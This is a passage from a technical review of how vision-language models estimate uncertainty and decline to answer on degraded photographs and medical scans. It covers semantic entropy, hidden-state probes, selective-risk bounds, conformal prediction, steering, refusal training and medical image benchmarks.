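where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$ and $d$ is the distance in meaning between two typical answers. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a distance of 1 between every pair, *U* is 0.46. An answer that survives the noise every time gives *U* = 0.

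On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that combine a photograph with general knowledge, this method had the highest error-detection AUROC for all five models:

| Model | Stated confidence | Average token probability | Semantic entropy | Visual semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
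| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from the noise. Adding it to ordinary semantic entropy raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.70 to 0.76, and the new formula added the remaining 0.02. Noise confined to the objects mentioned in the question or answer worked better than noise in the rest of the image (0.79 against 0.75), which suggests the method detects uncertainty about the relevant part of the image, not just a general sensitivity to noise.

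Answer probability did much worse here than on Ferdous's food photographs. Ferdous's models chose from four names and made few mistakes, while the models here answered in their own words and often needed facts that the picture didn't contain. A high AUROC on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same signal will work on another.

On VILP, the new method raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.54 to 0.65, which still leaves many errors undetected. It made almost no difference for Gemma3-4B (0.660 to 0.665). Ta and colleagues also show cases where the method fails because a wrong answer stays the same under noise or a right answer changes.

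None of the five test sets consists of degraded photographs, and the method may behave differently on them. The noise it adds has a standard deviation of 20, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale. That is between the middle and high noise levels in the benchmark by Saxena and colleagues. In a well-lit photograph with ink at 40 and paper at 200, the text stays readable with this noise. In Ferdous's most severe darkness, the same ink and paper would be at 6 and 30, and the noise would nearly hide the 24-point difference. The answers might then vary, which would be a useful warning, or the model might give the most common dose every time.

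### Evidence from blind people's photographs

A more realistic test suggests that a model's sampled answers do vary more when the image is poor, so models don't misread every poor photograph the same way each time. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used questions and photographs from blind people, and compared 150 cases in which annotators blamed the image for disagreement about the answer with cases that had little such uncertainty. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.85, and the probability of the whole answer did so with 0.84. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, which doesn't expose its internal signals, semantic entropy reached 0.81.

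These figures measure how well the scores separate poor photographs from good ones, not right answers from wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues deliberately altered images or questions, increases in the uncertainty scores were only weakly related to whether a right answer had become wrong. They also found that some scores may separate the photographs partly because the answers differ in length. For example, if a model gives longer answers to blurry photographs, the probability of the whole answer falls simply because it is the product of more probabilities.

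VL-Uncertainty, an older method that alters both the image and the question, did poorly in the same comparison, scoring 0.61 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.51 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The likely reason, according to Ta and colleagues, is that much of the apparent doubt about the image was sensitivity to the question's phrasing. When they varied both inputs, the answers grouped more by the wording of the question than by the version of the image.

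### Reading the model's internal activity

Repeated answers are slow and expensive. A probe avoids them by looking for signs of error in the hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the network passes to the next. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a study of text-only models, gives the simplest form:

$$\hat p(\text{wrong})=\sigma(w^{\top}u)$$

where *u* is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, *w* is a list of weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A developer collects answers, labels them right or wrong, and fits the weights to these labels. After that, each prediction takes a single multiplication of two vectors.

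A probe can predict errors before the model writes anything. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight VLMs to predict whether the coming answer would contain a hallucination, meaning an invented object or fact. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Gemma-3-12B, Phi-4-VL and Molmo-7B. For most models, the most informative vectors came from the question's tokens in the late layers, where the network has already combined text and image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe using only features from the vision encoder reached about 0.79. An app with such a probe could ask for another photograph without generating an answer first.

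*CLOSE* (2026) compares hidden states with a check that takes less compute, which is to ask the model whether an object it mentioned is really there and read the probability of "yes". Among mentions with similar probabilities, this check separated invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.77. Adding the hidden states raised the range to 0.65 to 0.86. The method trains without human labels, using approximate labels built from four automatic signals, including whether image evidence supports the word and whether the language prior overrides that evidence. It achieves 90% to 94% of the performance of a probe trained on real labels.

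Probes show only correlations, but this is less of a problem for an alarm than for an explanation, because a pattern can predict errors without causing them. An alarm can become unreliable, however, if the correlation changes. Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the hidden states of text models, and it became less accurate on questions from a different source than its training data. Training a probe on clear photographs and using it on dark ones creates the same kind of distribution shift. Training on photographs with several kinds of damage should help, but only if the damage resembles that in users' photographs.

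### Combining the sources

Sampling measures variation in the answers and can miss a problem in the image. Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, try to measure both. A small added network turns the encoder's vectors for the image and the question into probability distributions, and wider distributions are supposed to indicate more ambiguous input. From their width the method makes a first estimate of the uncertainty, $m_0$. The VLM then answers 50 times, and the software computes *V*, which is large when the hidden states of the answers point in many different directions. The combined estimate is a weighted average:

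$$m=\frac{\dfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\,m_0+\dfrac{n^2}{\tau^2}\,\dfrac{V-a}{n}}{\dfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2}+\dfrac{n^2}{\tau^2}}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *a* is the average value of *V* when uncertainty is zero, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\tau^2$ are the variances of the first estimate and of *V*. The source with less random variation gets more weight. The final score adds a multiple of the remaining standard deviation.

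Zhang and Carlone tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on three standard sets of questions about photographs. Their method, FUSE, detected errors with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.76 and 0.80, compared with 0.84, 0.71 and 0.76 for semantic entropy. Small differences between versions of FUSE mean little, because removing the added standard deviation changed one AUROC from 0.883 to 0.880 even though, by the paper's formulas, it is the same for every question and can't change the ranking.

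The contribution of the input is harder to interpret. Variation among answers scored 0.85, 0.75 and 0.76 on its own, close to the full method. The uncertainty estimate based only on the image and question scored 0.32, 0.23 and 0.28, so right answers tended to come with more input uncertainty than wrong ones. This estimate may still have helped, because the method fits the direction of its effect to sample data and could have treated higher input uncertainty as a sign of a right answer. But it would still not detect poor images, because input uncertainty on those should rise along with errors.

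FUSE also missed some errors in numbers. Asked how many calories a meal contained, the model wrongly answered "1000" in all five responses shown, and the uncertainty score was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its wrong answer for the year an aeroplane was built scored 0.03. A wrong dose read from a tablet box could go undetected in the same way, because it too is a short number that a model can repeat 50 times without variation.

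## Can a confidence threshold make a model decline at the right time?

A confidence threshold can make a model decline at the right time on images like those used to choose the threshold, and statistical methods can limit how often the accepted answers will be wrong. That limit no longer applies in conditions that were missing from those images. In experiments with darkness, glare and shortened video, fixed thresholds only sometimes kept errors down. Developers can also retrain or adjust a model to decline more readily, but it then declines some questions it could have answered.

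### A limit on the error rate

To choose a threshold, a developer needs calibration data, which are images with known answers that the model did not see in training. The developer runs the model on them and looks for a threshold above which errors are rare enough. The error rate in a limited sample may be low by chance, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to allow for this.

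Suppose the developer of the tablet app fixes a threshold in advance and tests it on 1,000 clear photographs. The app answers 900 and gets five wrong, an error rate of 0.56%. The true rate, over all future photographs of the same kind, could be higher. For *k* errors in *n* answers, the upper bound *b* on the selective risk solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

where *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. With five errors, 900 answers and *δ* = 0.05, *b* is about 1.2%. If the true rate were higher than that, 900 answers would contain five errors or fewer less than 5% of the time.

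This calculation is valid only for a threshold fixed in advance. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one is more likely to pick one that did well by chance. To correct for this, Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm divides *δ* by the number of steps in its search, which repeatedly halves the range and takes about log₂ *m* steps for *m* images. For 1,000 images, there are ten steps with *δ* = 0.005 each, and the same five errors give a bound of about 1.6%.

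The method works with any confidence score, calibrated or not, because it uses only the score's ranking of the answers. With a poor score the bound still holds, but the system has to decline more questions to reach a low error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with *δ* = 0.001. On new photographs the network answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. By declining the other 21%, it avoided errors on about 6% of all the photographs and withheld right answers on about 16%.

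### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose the developer has 99 labelled photographs of tablet boxes. The software scores each one as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct dose. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff, say 0.8. For a new photograph, the set then includes every dose with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 200 mg a probability of 0.55, 100 mg 0.40 and 250 mg 0.05, the set contains 200 mg and 100 mg, and the app can ask for another picture. The new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct dose.

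As Ortiz points out, this is an average over all inputs and does not apply to any particular one. It also does not limit the errors among the questions the app answers. Suppose the sets contain the right dose for 900 of 1,000 photographs, and the app answers only when the set contains a single dose, which happens 500 times. If all 100 failures are among those 500, a fifth of the app's answers are wrong.

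A conformal rule can also limit how often a system rejects good images, but how well it catches bad ones depends on the score it uses. Ahmed and colleagues set such a rule to reject about 10% of images that matched their question, then applied it to blank and mismatched images. Without a rule, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 74% of the questions about those images as if the picture supported an answer, according to a strict automatic judge. That figure fell to 23% when the rule used a score from SigLIP, a separate model that rates how well an image matches a text, but only to 59% when it used semantic entropy.

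### What changes when the camera is dark

Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound assumes that the calibration images and the new images are independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and new images is equally likely. If the developer took all the calibration photographs by day and a user takes the next one at night, neither condition holds.

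A small share of dark images can push the error rate above the limit. Suppose the app still errs on 0.56% of the clear photographs it answers but on 20% of the dark ones. If one answered photograph in ten is dark, the overall error rate is 2.5%, about twice the 1.2% bound, which was calculated correctly but for a different set of photographs.

Adding dark photographs to the calibration data helps only if they appear there in the same proportion as in use. Even then, the bound limits only the average error rate across all photographs. A woman who always photographs her tablets in a dim kitchen faces the error rate for dark photographs, which may be far above that average. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on answered dark photographs is at most 1%, the developer needs about 300 of them with no errors. If the model answers only 39% of dark photographs, the developer has to label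 about 770 to get 300 answers.

### A threshold from clean images, tested in darkness and glare

In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (July 2026), Ferdous measured how such a shift affects a threshold. The study compares three versions of Qwen2-VL that fit on the same 16 GB graphics card: the 2-billion-parameter model (2B) at full precision, the same model quantized, and a quantized 7-billion-parameter model (7B). Quantization saves memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits, here four instead of 16.

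Ferdous chose a threshold on answer probability that let each quantized model answer 90% of 100 clean food photographs, then used the same threshold on degraded versions. The last column of the table is calculated using the bound from the example above, assuming the threshold was fixed in advance.

| Quantized model | Images | Answered out of 100 | Wrong answers | 95% upper bound on selective risk |
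|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Clean | 90 | 2 | 6.8% |
| 2B | Severe darkness | 48 | 6 | 23% |
| 2B | Severe glare | 65 | 12 | 28% |
| 7B | Clean | 90 | 0 | 3.3% |
| 7B | Severe darkness | 39 | 0 | 7.4% |
| 7B | Severe glare | 44 | 0 | 6.6% |

The smaller model gave wrong answers on 12% of all photographs with glare, or 18% of those it didn't decline. The larger model's threshold let no wrong answers through in any condition. Ferdous concludes that only this threshold can be trusted after calibration, but 39 correct answers could also come from a model with a true error rate of 7%. The test was also fairly easy, because the degraded images were versions of the same photographs used to set the threshold.

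The 7B model avoided errors by declining more. In severe darkness it chose the right dish for 80 of the 100 photographs, but the system accepted only 39 of these answers. It withheld the other 41 along with all 20 wrong answers, so about two thirds of its abstentions were needless. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Answering everything scores 80 − 20*c*, and using the threshold scores 39. The threshold is therefore better whenever a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. This condition is easily met when the answer is the dose of a medicine, but may not be when it is the name of a dish.

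Quantization may explain part of the smaller model's failure. It lowered the 2B model's average accuracy by only 1.6 points, but the average error-detection AUROC of its answer probability fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The quantized model also often did not follow the requested format and replied with only a dish name. In those replies, the first token's probability depends on uncertainty about both the format and the dish, which could make it a worse guide to errors. Ferdous gives no threshold results for the 2B model at full precision, so it is unclear whether fewer of that version's errors would have passed the threshold.

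### Two accuracies for the same model

In severe darkness, the full-precision 2B model was 60% accurate in this study but 22% accurate in the paper that Ferdous dated one day earlier. Both studies used 100 photographs from the same collection, the same random seed and the same darkness setting, and the gap is far too large to be chance in a sample of that size. This study does not mention the earlier figure.

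A difference in scoring may be part of the cause, but it probably isn't all of it. Only the later paper describes giving credit for a bare dish name, one without a confidence. The 2B model gave a readable confidence in about 99% of its 1,900 later replies, so fewer than 30 lacked one. Even if all of these were correct bare names for dark photographs, refusing them credit would lower the accuracy only to about 32%. The earlier scoring also seems to have accepted bare names from the other model, SmolVLM, which usually replied that way and still scored 97% on clean images.

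The prompts also differed, and a small model may guess differently when the wording changes. The software that darkened or resized the photographs, or the random noise it added, may also have differed. Ferdous has published every reply from the later study, so comparing them with the earlier replies to the same dark photographs should settle the question.

The discrepancy matters for thresholds because the two runs would lead to different decisions. In the earlier run, answer probability barely fell in severe darkness, so a threshold set on clean images would probably have let many errors through. A threshold is calibrated for the whole system, including the prompt, the image processing and the software that reads the reply, so a developer who changes any of these has to recalibrate it.

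### Removing evidence from a video

Ortiz removed evidence by cutting video frames, without blurring or darkening any. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first using 15 to 18 frames and then using six. It stated its confidence with each answer, and the system accepted answers with confidence above a threshold of 0.71.

| Frames | Error rate, all answers | Average stated confidence | Coverage at the threshold | Selective risk at the threshold |
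|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18 | 23.6% | 0.82 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 0.79 | 53.7% | 9.3% |

When the model lost two thirds of its frames, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points and its average stated confidence by 3.2 points, which is nearly the right amount. Ortiz argues that confidence fell far too little, because the median stayed at 0.9 despite the missing frames. But confidence should follow the chance of being right rather than the number of frames, and Ortiz acknowledges that many of the questions could still be answered from six frames. The threshold also kept the error rate steady. It would have rejected an answer that Ortiz uses to illustrate overconfidence, in which the model was wrong about two dogs with a confidence of 0.70.

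The results by question type better support Ortiz's concern. For questions about what is visible, such as who is in the scene or where it takes place, coverage stayed at 81% when the frames were removed, but the error rate among accepted answers rose from about 7% to 14%. For questions about the order of events, coverage fell from 53% to 40% and the error rate fell from 17% to 7.5%. These changes cancelled out, so the overall error rate stayed level, but an app that received mostly questions about what is visible would have become less reliable. With only 100 questions of each type, the rise in the error rate for those questions amounts to just five extra errors, so a larger test is needed to confirm it.

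Answer probability changed less than stated confidence did. In a separate run where the model replied with a single letter, Ortiz supplied frames from only the first half of each video. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the chosen option fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. With frames from only the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and the probability did not fall.

Ortiz recommends that developers monitor the evidence directly, for instance by counting frames, because the abstention rate changes too little to reveal a shift. For photographs, developers could use an image-quality gate instead of a frame count.

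### Training for a better confidence score

Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, use training to make the score rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably. Ordinary training finds one value for each of a network's weights. Variational training finds an average and a variance for each weight, so the variance records how precisely the data determine it. To answer a question, the software draws 64 sets of weights, runs the model once with each, and computes

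$$g=\bar\mu-\bar\sigma$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average probability of the chosen answer over the 64 runs and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that probability. With three runs for simplicity, probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 give a score of 0.90. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.76 have the same average but give a score of 0.78, because the answer depends more on which weights the software happened to draw.

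The largest model tested, BEiT-3 large, answers questions about everyday photographs by choosing from 3,129 possible answers. At a selective risk of 1%, variational training raised its coverage from 32% to 37%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 79%. The system therefore still withheld about 42 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 47 after ordinary training. A single run with the average weights reached 35% coverage, so much of the benefit does not require 64 runs.

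These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Wieczorek and colleagues chose each threshold on the test questions themselves. They also tested a distribution shift by mixing in harder questions. Accuracy fell equally fast with both kinds of training, but the variational model stayed better calibrated and still had higher coverage, though coverage fell for both. The harder questions came with ordinary photographs, so the result may not apply to dark or blurred ones.

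### Steering a model towards abstention

Gupta and Chakraborty found that suppressing a direction in a model's internal activity turned refusals into answers. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, push the other way. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. On a set of practice questions, they identify three features that are most active when the model rightly abstains and three that are most active when it rightly answers. While the model processes a new question, the software changes its internal activity *h* to

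$$\tilde h=h+g(x)\,\alpha\Bigl(\sum_{j\in A}d_j-\sum_{j\in C}d_j\Bigr)$$

Here *A* and *C* are the abstaining and answering features, $d_j$ is the direction of feature *j*, and *α* sets the strength. The factor *g*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the question already activates the abstaining features, so answerable questions should receive a weaker push. The method requires no retraining and adds about 1% to the response time.

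Hasanov and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6 7B on UNK-VQA, a multiple-choice benchmark in which some questions do not match their image and so cannot be answered. Correct abstentions rose from 33% to 50% of the unanswerable questions, while right answers fell from 37.5% to 31.5% of the answerable ones. If right answers and correct abstentions count equally and wrong answers carry no penalty, this change improves the total score only when more than about a quarter of the questions are unanswerable. A prompt that told the model not to guess raised correct abstentions to 94% but cut right answers to 6%.

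The steering strength *α* works like a threshold. Raising it from 1 to 7 increased correct abstentions from 38% to 54% but reduced correct answers from 36% to 29.5%. A simpler method, which adds a constant to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option, nearly matched this at one setting, with 54% correct abstentions and 29% correct answers. At a milder setting, with 31% correct answers, it reached only 43% correct abstentions, compared with 50% for steering. The practice questions had mismatched pictures, absent objects, false premises or missing answer options, so the features may not respond to a photograph that is just too dark.

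### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues reduced mirage answers with training whose main stage is called support completion. This stage shows the model each question with four different images: its own, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and an unrelated one. The model is trained to answer normally in the first case and refuse in the other three. An earlier stage trains the connection between the vision encoder and the language model to distinguish the right image from wrong ones.

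Training on blank and wrong images was essential. When trained only on questions paired with the correct images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 96% of questions about blank or wrong images as if it had the evidence. Adding refusals of unanswerable questions about valid images lowered that rate only to 77%. With blank and wrong images in the training data, it fell to 6%.

The random seed used in training strongly affected how often the model declined questions with valid images. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times, changing only the seed. The four versions declined 3.5%, 7%, 24% and 25% of these questions, compared with 2.6% on average before training. The two versions that declined most often gave mirage answers to about 6% of the questions with blank or wrong images, while the other two gave them to 12% and 14%. One version of InternVL3-8B declined 44% of the questions with valid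 images, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

A developer can partly correct excessive refusal after training by lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal. For one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut refusals on valid images from 29% to 10% in a development test, while mirages rose from 6% to 10%. Giving the untrained model instructions instead led to more refusals of valid images. When told to abstain if unsure, it had a mirage rate of 7% but refused 38% of valid images. When first asked whether the image supported the question, it had a mirage rate under 1% but refused 71% of valid images.

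Ahmed and colleagues also blurred the valid images, although the training had included no blurred images paired with refusals. The table compares the untrained model with a version trained by support completion alone. The share of wrong answers is the total minus right answers and abstentions. It is approximate because different automatic judges counted right answers and abstentions.

| Blur strength | Untrained: right / declined / wrong | Trained: right / declined / wrong |
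|---|---|---|
| None | 45% / 10% / 45% | 51% / 22% / 27% |
| 2 | 43% / 9% / 49% | 47% / 27% / 27% |
| 4 | 36% / 13% / 51% | 36% / 44% / 20% |
| 8 | 23% / 27% / 49% | 15% / 75% / 10% |

At the strongest blur, the trained model gave about 9 fewer right answers and 39 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the untrained model. With milder blur it gave at least as many right answers, so most of its additional abstentions replaced errors. The comparison slightly favors the trained model, because its training also taught it to answer this type of question. On unblurred images, a version trained only on valid images got 56% right, about 4 to 6 percentage points more than the version that learned to decline. The blur test covers a single training run, and results on clear images varied so much between seeds that another run could decline far more or far less often.

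## How do models behave on degraded medical images?

The VLMs tested so far usually lose a few percentage points of accuracy on degraded medical images and seldom warn that an image is unreadable. Their internal confidence signals partly predict errors, but a hospital that used them to decide which answers to accept without review would currently have to tolerate a high error rate.

A blurred photograph of a tablet box is easy to retake, but a second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, and a patient who moved during an MRI scan because of pain may move again. Clinicians therefore often work with the images they have, so a useful warning has to distinguish poor scans that still answer the clinical question from those that don't.

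### How medical images go wrong

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and software computes a cross-section from the measurements. The scanner can lower the radiation dose in two ways, and both reduce image quality. It can send fewer X-ray photons, which makes each measurement noisier. When a detector counts *N* photons on average, the count varies by about √*N*, so the relative noise is 1/√*N*. A reading of 10,000 photons varies by about 1%, and cutting the dose to a quarter doubles that to 2%. Alternatively, the scanner can measure from fewer angles (sparse-view CT), but the gaps between angles cause streaks across the image.

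An MRI scanner collects its measurements one after another, and each one contributes to the whole image. So if a patient moves partway through, ghosts, which are faint displaced copies of a structure, can appear even in parts of the image showing tissue that stayed still. Unevenness in the scanner's fields causes another common fault, the bias field, in which brightness changes gradually from one side of the image to the other.

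An endoscope carries its own light into the body. Tissue twice as far from a small lamp receives about a quarter of the light, so a single frame can have glare in the foreground and near-black folds behind it.

A streak or a ghost can hide a lesion or look like one, while the rest of the picture stays sharp.

Imperfect images are common in practice, though useless ones seem to be rare. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, two radiologists rated the quality of 377 chest radiographs. One judged 68% adequate. The other judged 76% adequate and only four images non-diagnostic.

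### Does accuracy collapse?

MedQ-Deg (Liu et al., March 2026) is the broadest test of VLMs on degraded medical images. It has 24,894 multiple-choice questions about MRI, CT, X-ray, ultrasound and endoscopy images, magnified skin photographs and stained tissue slides. A program produces the 18 types of degradation. About 20,600 of the questions come with a degraded image, and the rest presumably use the clean versions.

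Three radiologists set two severity levels for each type of degradation after looking at a continuous range of strengths. At the mild level, the diagnostic features remain intact, and at the severe level, a diagnosis is difficult but still possible. These levels have a clinical meaning that a blur radius lacks. The radiologists also discarded about 8% of the image–question pairs, including those with questions that a model could easily answer from the text alone.

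Liu and colleagues tested 40 models from 2025 or earlier, among them GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the project's website, Liu and colleagues describe the result as a "severe accuracy collapse". Their own tables do not support that description. Averaged over both levels of degradation, accuracy fell by 3.0 points when each of six clinical skills counts equally, and by 3.6 points when each of five categories of degradation does. The paper also lists every model's accuracy at each level, which gives these averages:

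| Models | Clean | Mild | Severe | Fall from clean to severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 commercial | 65.9% | 65.0% | 60.2% | 5.7 points |
| 21 open, general-purpose | 58.6% | 57.3% | 52.8% | 5.8 points |
| 10 medical | 63.7% | 62.5% | 57.9% | 5.8 points |
| All 40 | 61.5% | 60.4% | 55.7% | 5.8 points |

Even at the severe level, scores fell by only 3.1 points for Janus-Pro-7B to 8.6 for Gemma-3-27B, the smallest and largest drops. The open model InternVL3-78B scored higher on severely degraded images than 30 of the 40 models did on clean ones, so the choice of model mattered more than image quality. Medical training did not make models more robust on average.

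A fall of 5.8 points is still serious. It means 58 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and if random guessing would score about 25%, it removes roughly a sixth of the accuracy above chance. But the same models gave about 385 wrong answers per 1,000 on clean images, so a hospital that rejected every poor scan would still face most of the errors.

Liu and colleagues also report a "cliff effect", because accuracy falls by an average of 4.6 points between the mild and severe levels, compared with 1.2 points between clean and mild. However, the radiologists did not try to space the levels evenly, and two levels are too few to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline.

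Artefacts specific to medical scanners, such as sparse-view streaks, lowered accuracy the most, by 5.4 points over the two levels. Changes in brightness and contrast lowered it by only 2.0 points. "Motion interference" lowered it by 4.6 points, but this category has little to do with patient movement. In 91% of its cases the program only rotated the image, and the benchmark puts motion blur and MRI ghosts in other categories. A rotated scan keeps nearly all its information, so this result mostly shows that models read tilted images badly.

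Accuracy fell least on treatment questions, but this does not show that the models are robust on them. Accuracy on these questions averaged only about 20% with degraded images, and several open models got none right, so the models had little accuracy to lose. The benchmark also contains only 148 treatment questions with degraded images.

Liu and colleagues checked the simulated damage against real damage by running the models on 2,000 questions about images that were originally of poor quality. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the simulated damage. As with the street-scene models, this supports using the benchmark to choose between models but not to predict their error rates in use.

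Extra training may reduce the losses. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, built an earlier benchmark, MediMeta-C, by adding several kinds of corruption to existing medical datasets. They also developed RobustMedCLIP by training a small set of weights in an existing model on a few labelled examples. The model matches images to short texts and does not write answers. They report that this training improves robustness and preserves performance across types of image. Greater robustness reduces errors on poor scans but does not by itself help users identify the errors that remain.

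### What the "calibration shift" measures

Liu and colleagues make a second claim, that models grow more overconfident as images get worse. They call this an AI version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves. The confidence in question is not something the models state. The software asks each question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of answer, and measures how well the ten replies agree:

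$$C(x)=1-\frac{H(x)}{\log K},\qquad H(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i$$

Here *K* is the number of answer options and *p*ᵢ is the share of replies that choose option *i*. If all ten replies agree, *C* is 1. If they split evenly over all the options, it is 0. The calibration shift is the average of *C* over all questions minus the model's accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{calib}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}C(x)-\text{accuracy}$$

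The model is prompted to answer with a single letter, so the ten replies are in effect a small sample from the probabilities it assigned to the letters. *C* is therefore closer to answer probability or semantic entropy than to stated confidence, and a clinician using the model would never see it.

*C* is also on a different scale from accuracy. Suppose a model's ten replies to a question with four options split seven, two and one. Then *C* is 0.42. If those shares matched the true chances of each option being right, the most common answer would be right 70% of the time, and the calibration shift would be −0.28 even though the model was perfectly calibrated. A shift of zero is therefore not the same as good calibration. The formula tends to make confidence look low, yet the shift was positive for every model at every level. This strengthens the part of the finding that the models' replies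 are much more consistent than their accuracy justifies.

The evidence for a Dunning–Kruger effect is weaker. A model meets the definition if its accuracy falls and its calibration shift does not. For example, if accuracy falls by 6 points and agreement by 5, the shift rises by one point and the model qualifies, even though its confidence fell almost as much as its accuracy. If agreement did not fall at all, the average shift would rise by about 5.8 points at the severe level. Liu and colleagues plot the values without listing them, so it is hard to tell how close the typical model is to either case.

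They also report that weaker models are more overconfident than stronger ones. This is partly because the formula for calibration shift subtracts accuracy, so two models whose replies agree equally often will differ in calibration shift by exactly the difference in their accuracy. It would be more useful to report how well this agreement detects errors, measured by AUROC.

### Do models flag images that nobody could read?

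MedQ-Deg cannot test this, because radiologists removed the unreadable images and the prompt allows only a letter as an answer. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) included such images on purpose in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*. They took 200 brain MRI images, 200 chest X-rays and 200 OCT images (cross-sections of the retina made with light). Half of each set showed disease. A program then added noise, motion, a bias field, rotation or cropping. Weak artefacts leave the image readable, while strong ones are supposed to make it impossible to tell healthy from diseased.

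Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 11B, Google's medical model MedGemma, and BiomedCLIP, which only assigns probabilities to fixed labels. The table shows the study's averages. They report the effect of weak artefacts as a percentage of the original accuracy, which the fourth column converts roughly into percentage points.

| Images | Accuracy on originals | Relative change with weak artefacts | Change in points | Strong artefacts flagged |
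|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | about −2 | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | about −5 | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | about −6 | 11.5% |

Guessing would score 50% here, so these models' accuracy had little room to fall. Some individual results were far worse than the averages. For example, weak noise reduced BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 76% to 47%.

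Flagging rates were low on average but varied widely between models and artefacts. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of the MRI images with strong noise and 82.5% of those with strong motion, whereas GPT-4o flagged only 23% of those with strong motion. That Claude model flagged none of the strongly rotated images, which may be reasonable because a rotated scan still contains its tumour. If models never flagged rotation or cropping, and the average weights all five artefacts equally, the rate for the other three would be about 32% on MRI and 20% on the other images, which is still low for supposedly unreadable images.

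The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the model. For one kind of strong artefact on MRI, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of images when it could answer freely, but 5% when the prompt asked only for a category. Software often requires a fixed category because it is easy to process, but that format has no place for a warning.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues counted refusals and warnings about image quality as wrong answers. On chest X-rays with weak motion artifacts, GPT-4o found 81% of the diseased cases when it had to name a category and 33% when it reasoned step by step. They attribute the difference mainly to refusals. They also suspect that GPT-4o improved on MRI images with a weak bias field because it refused fewer of them. This scoring therefore cannot separate changes in diagnostic ability from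 changes in how often the model refuses or warns.

Some of the wrong answers were false alarms. On chest X-rays with weak artefacts, the Claude models detected more of the diseased cases but were less accurate overall. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models mistook the added haze for disease.

MedGemma's written reasoning sometimes contradicted its conclusion. On chest X-rays, this happened with 20% of the original images and 43% of those with weak motion. A second program could look for such contradictions and send those cases to a clinician, although the contradictions also occurred on many good images.

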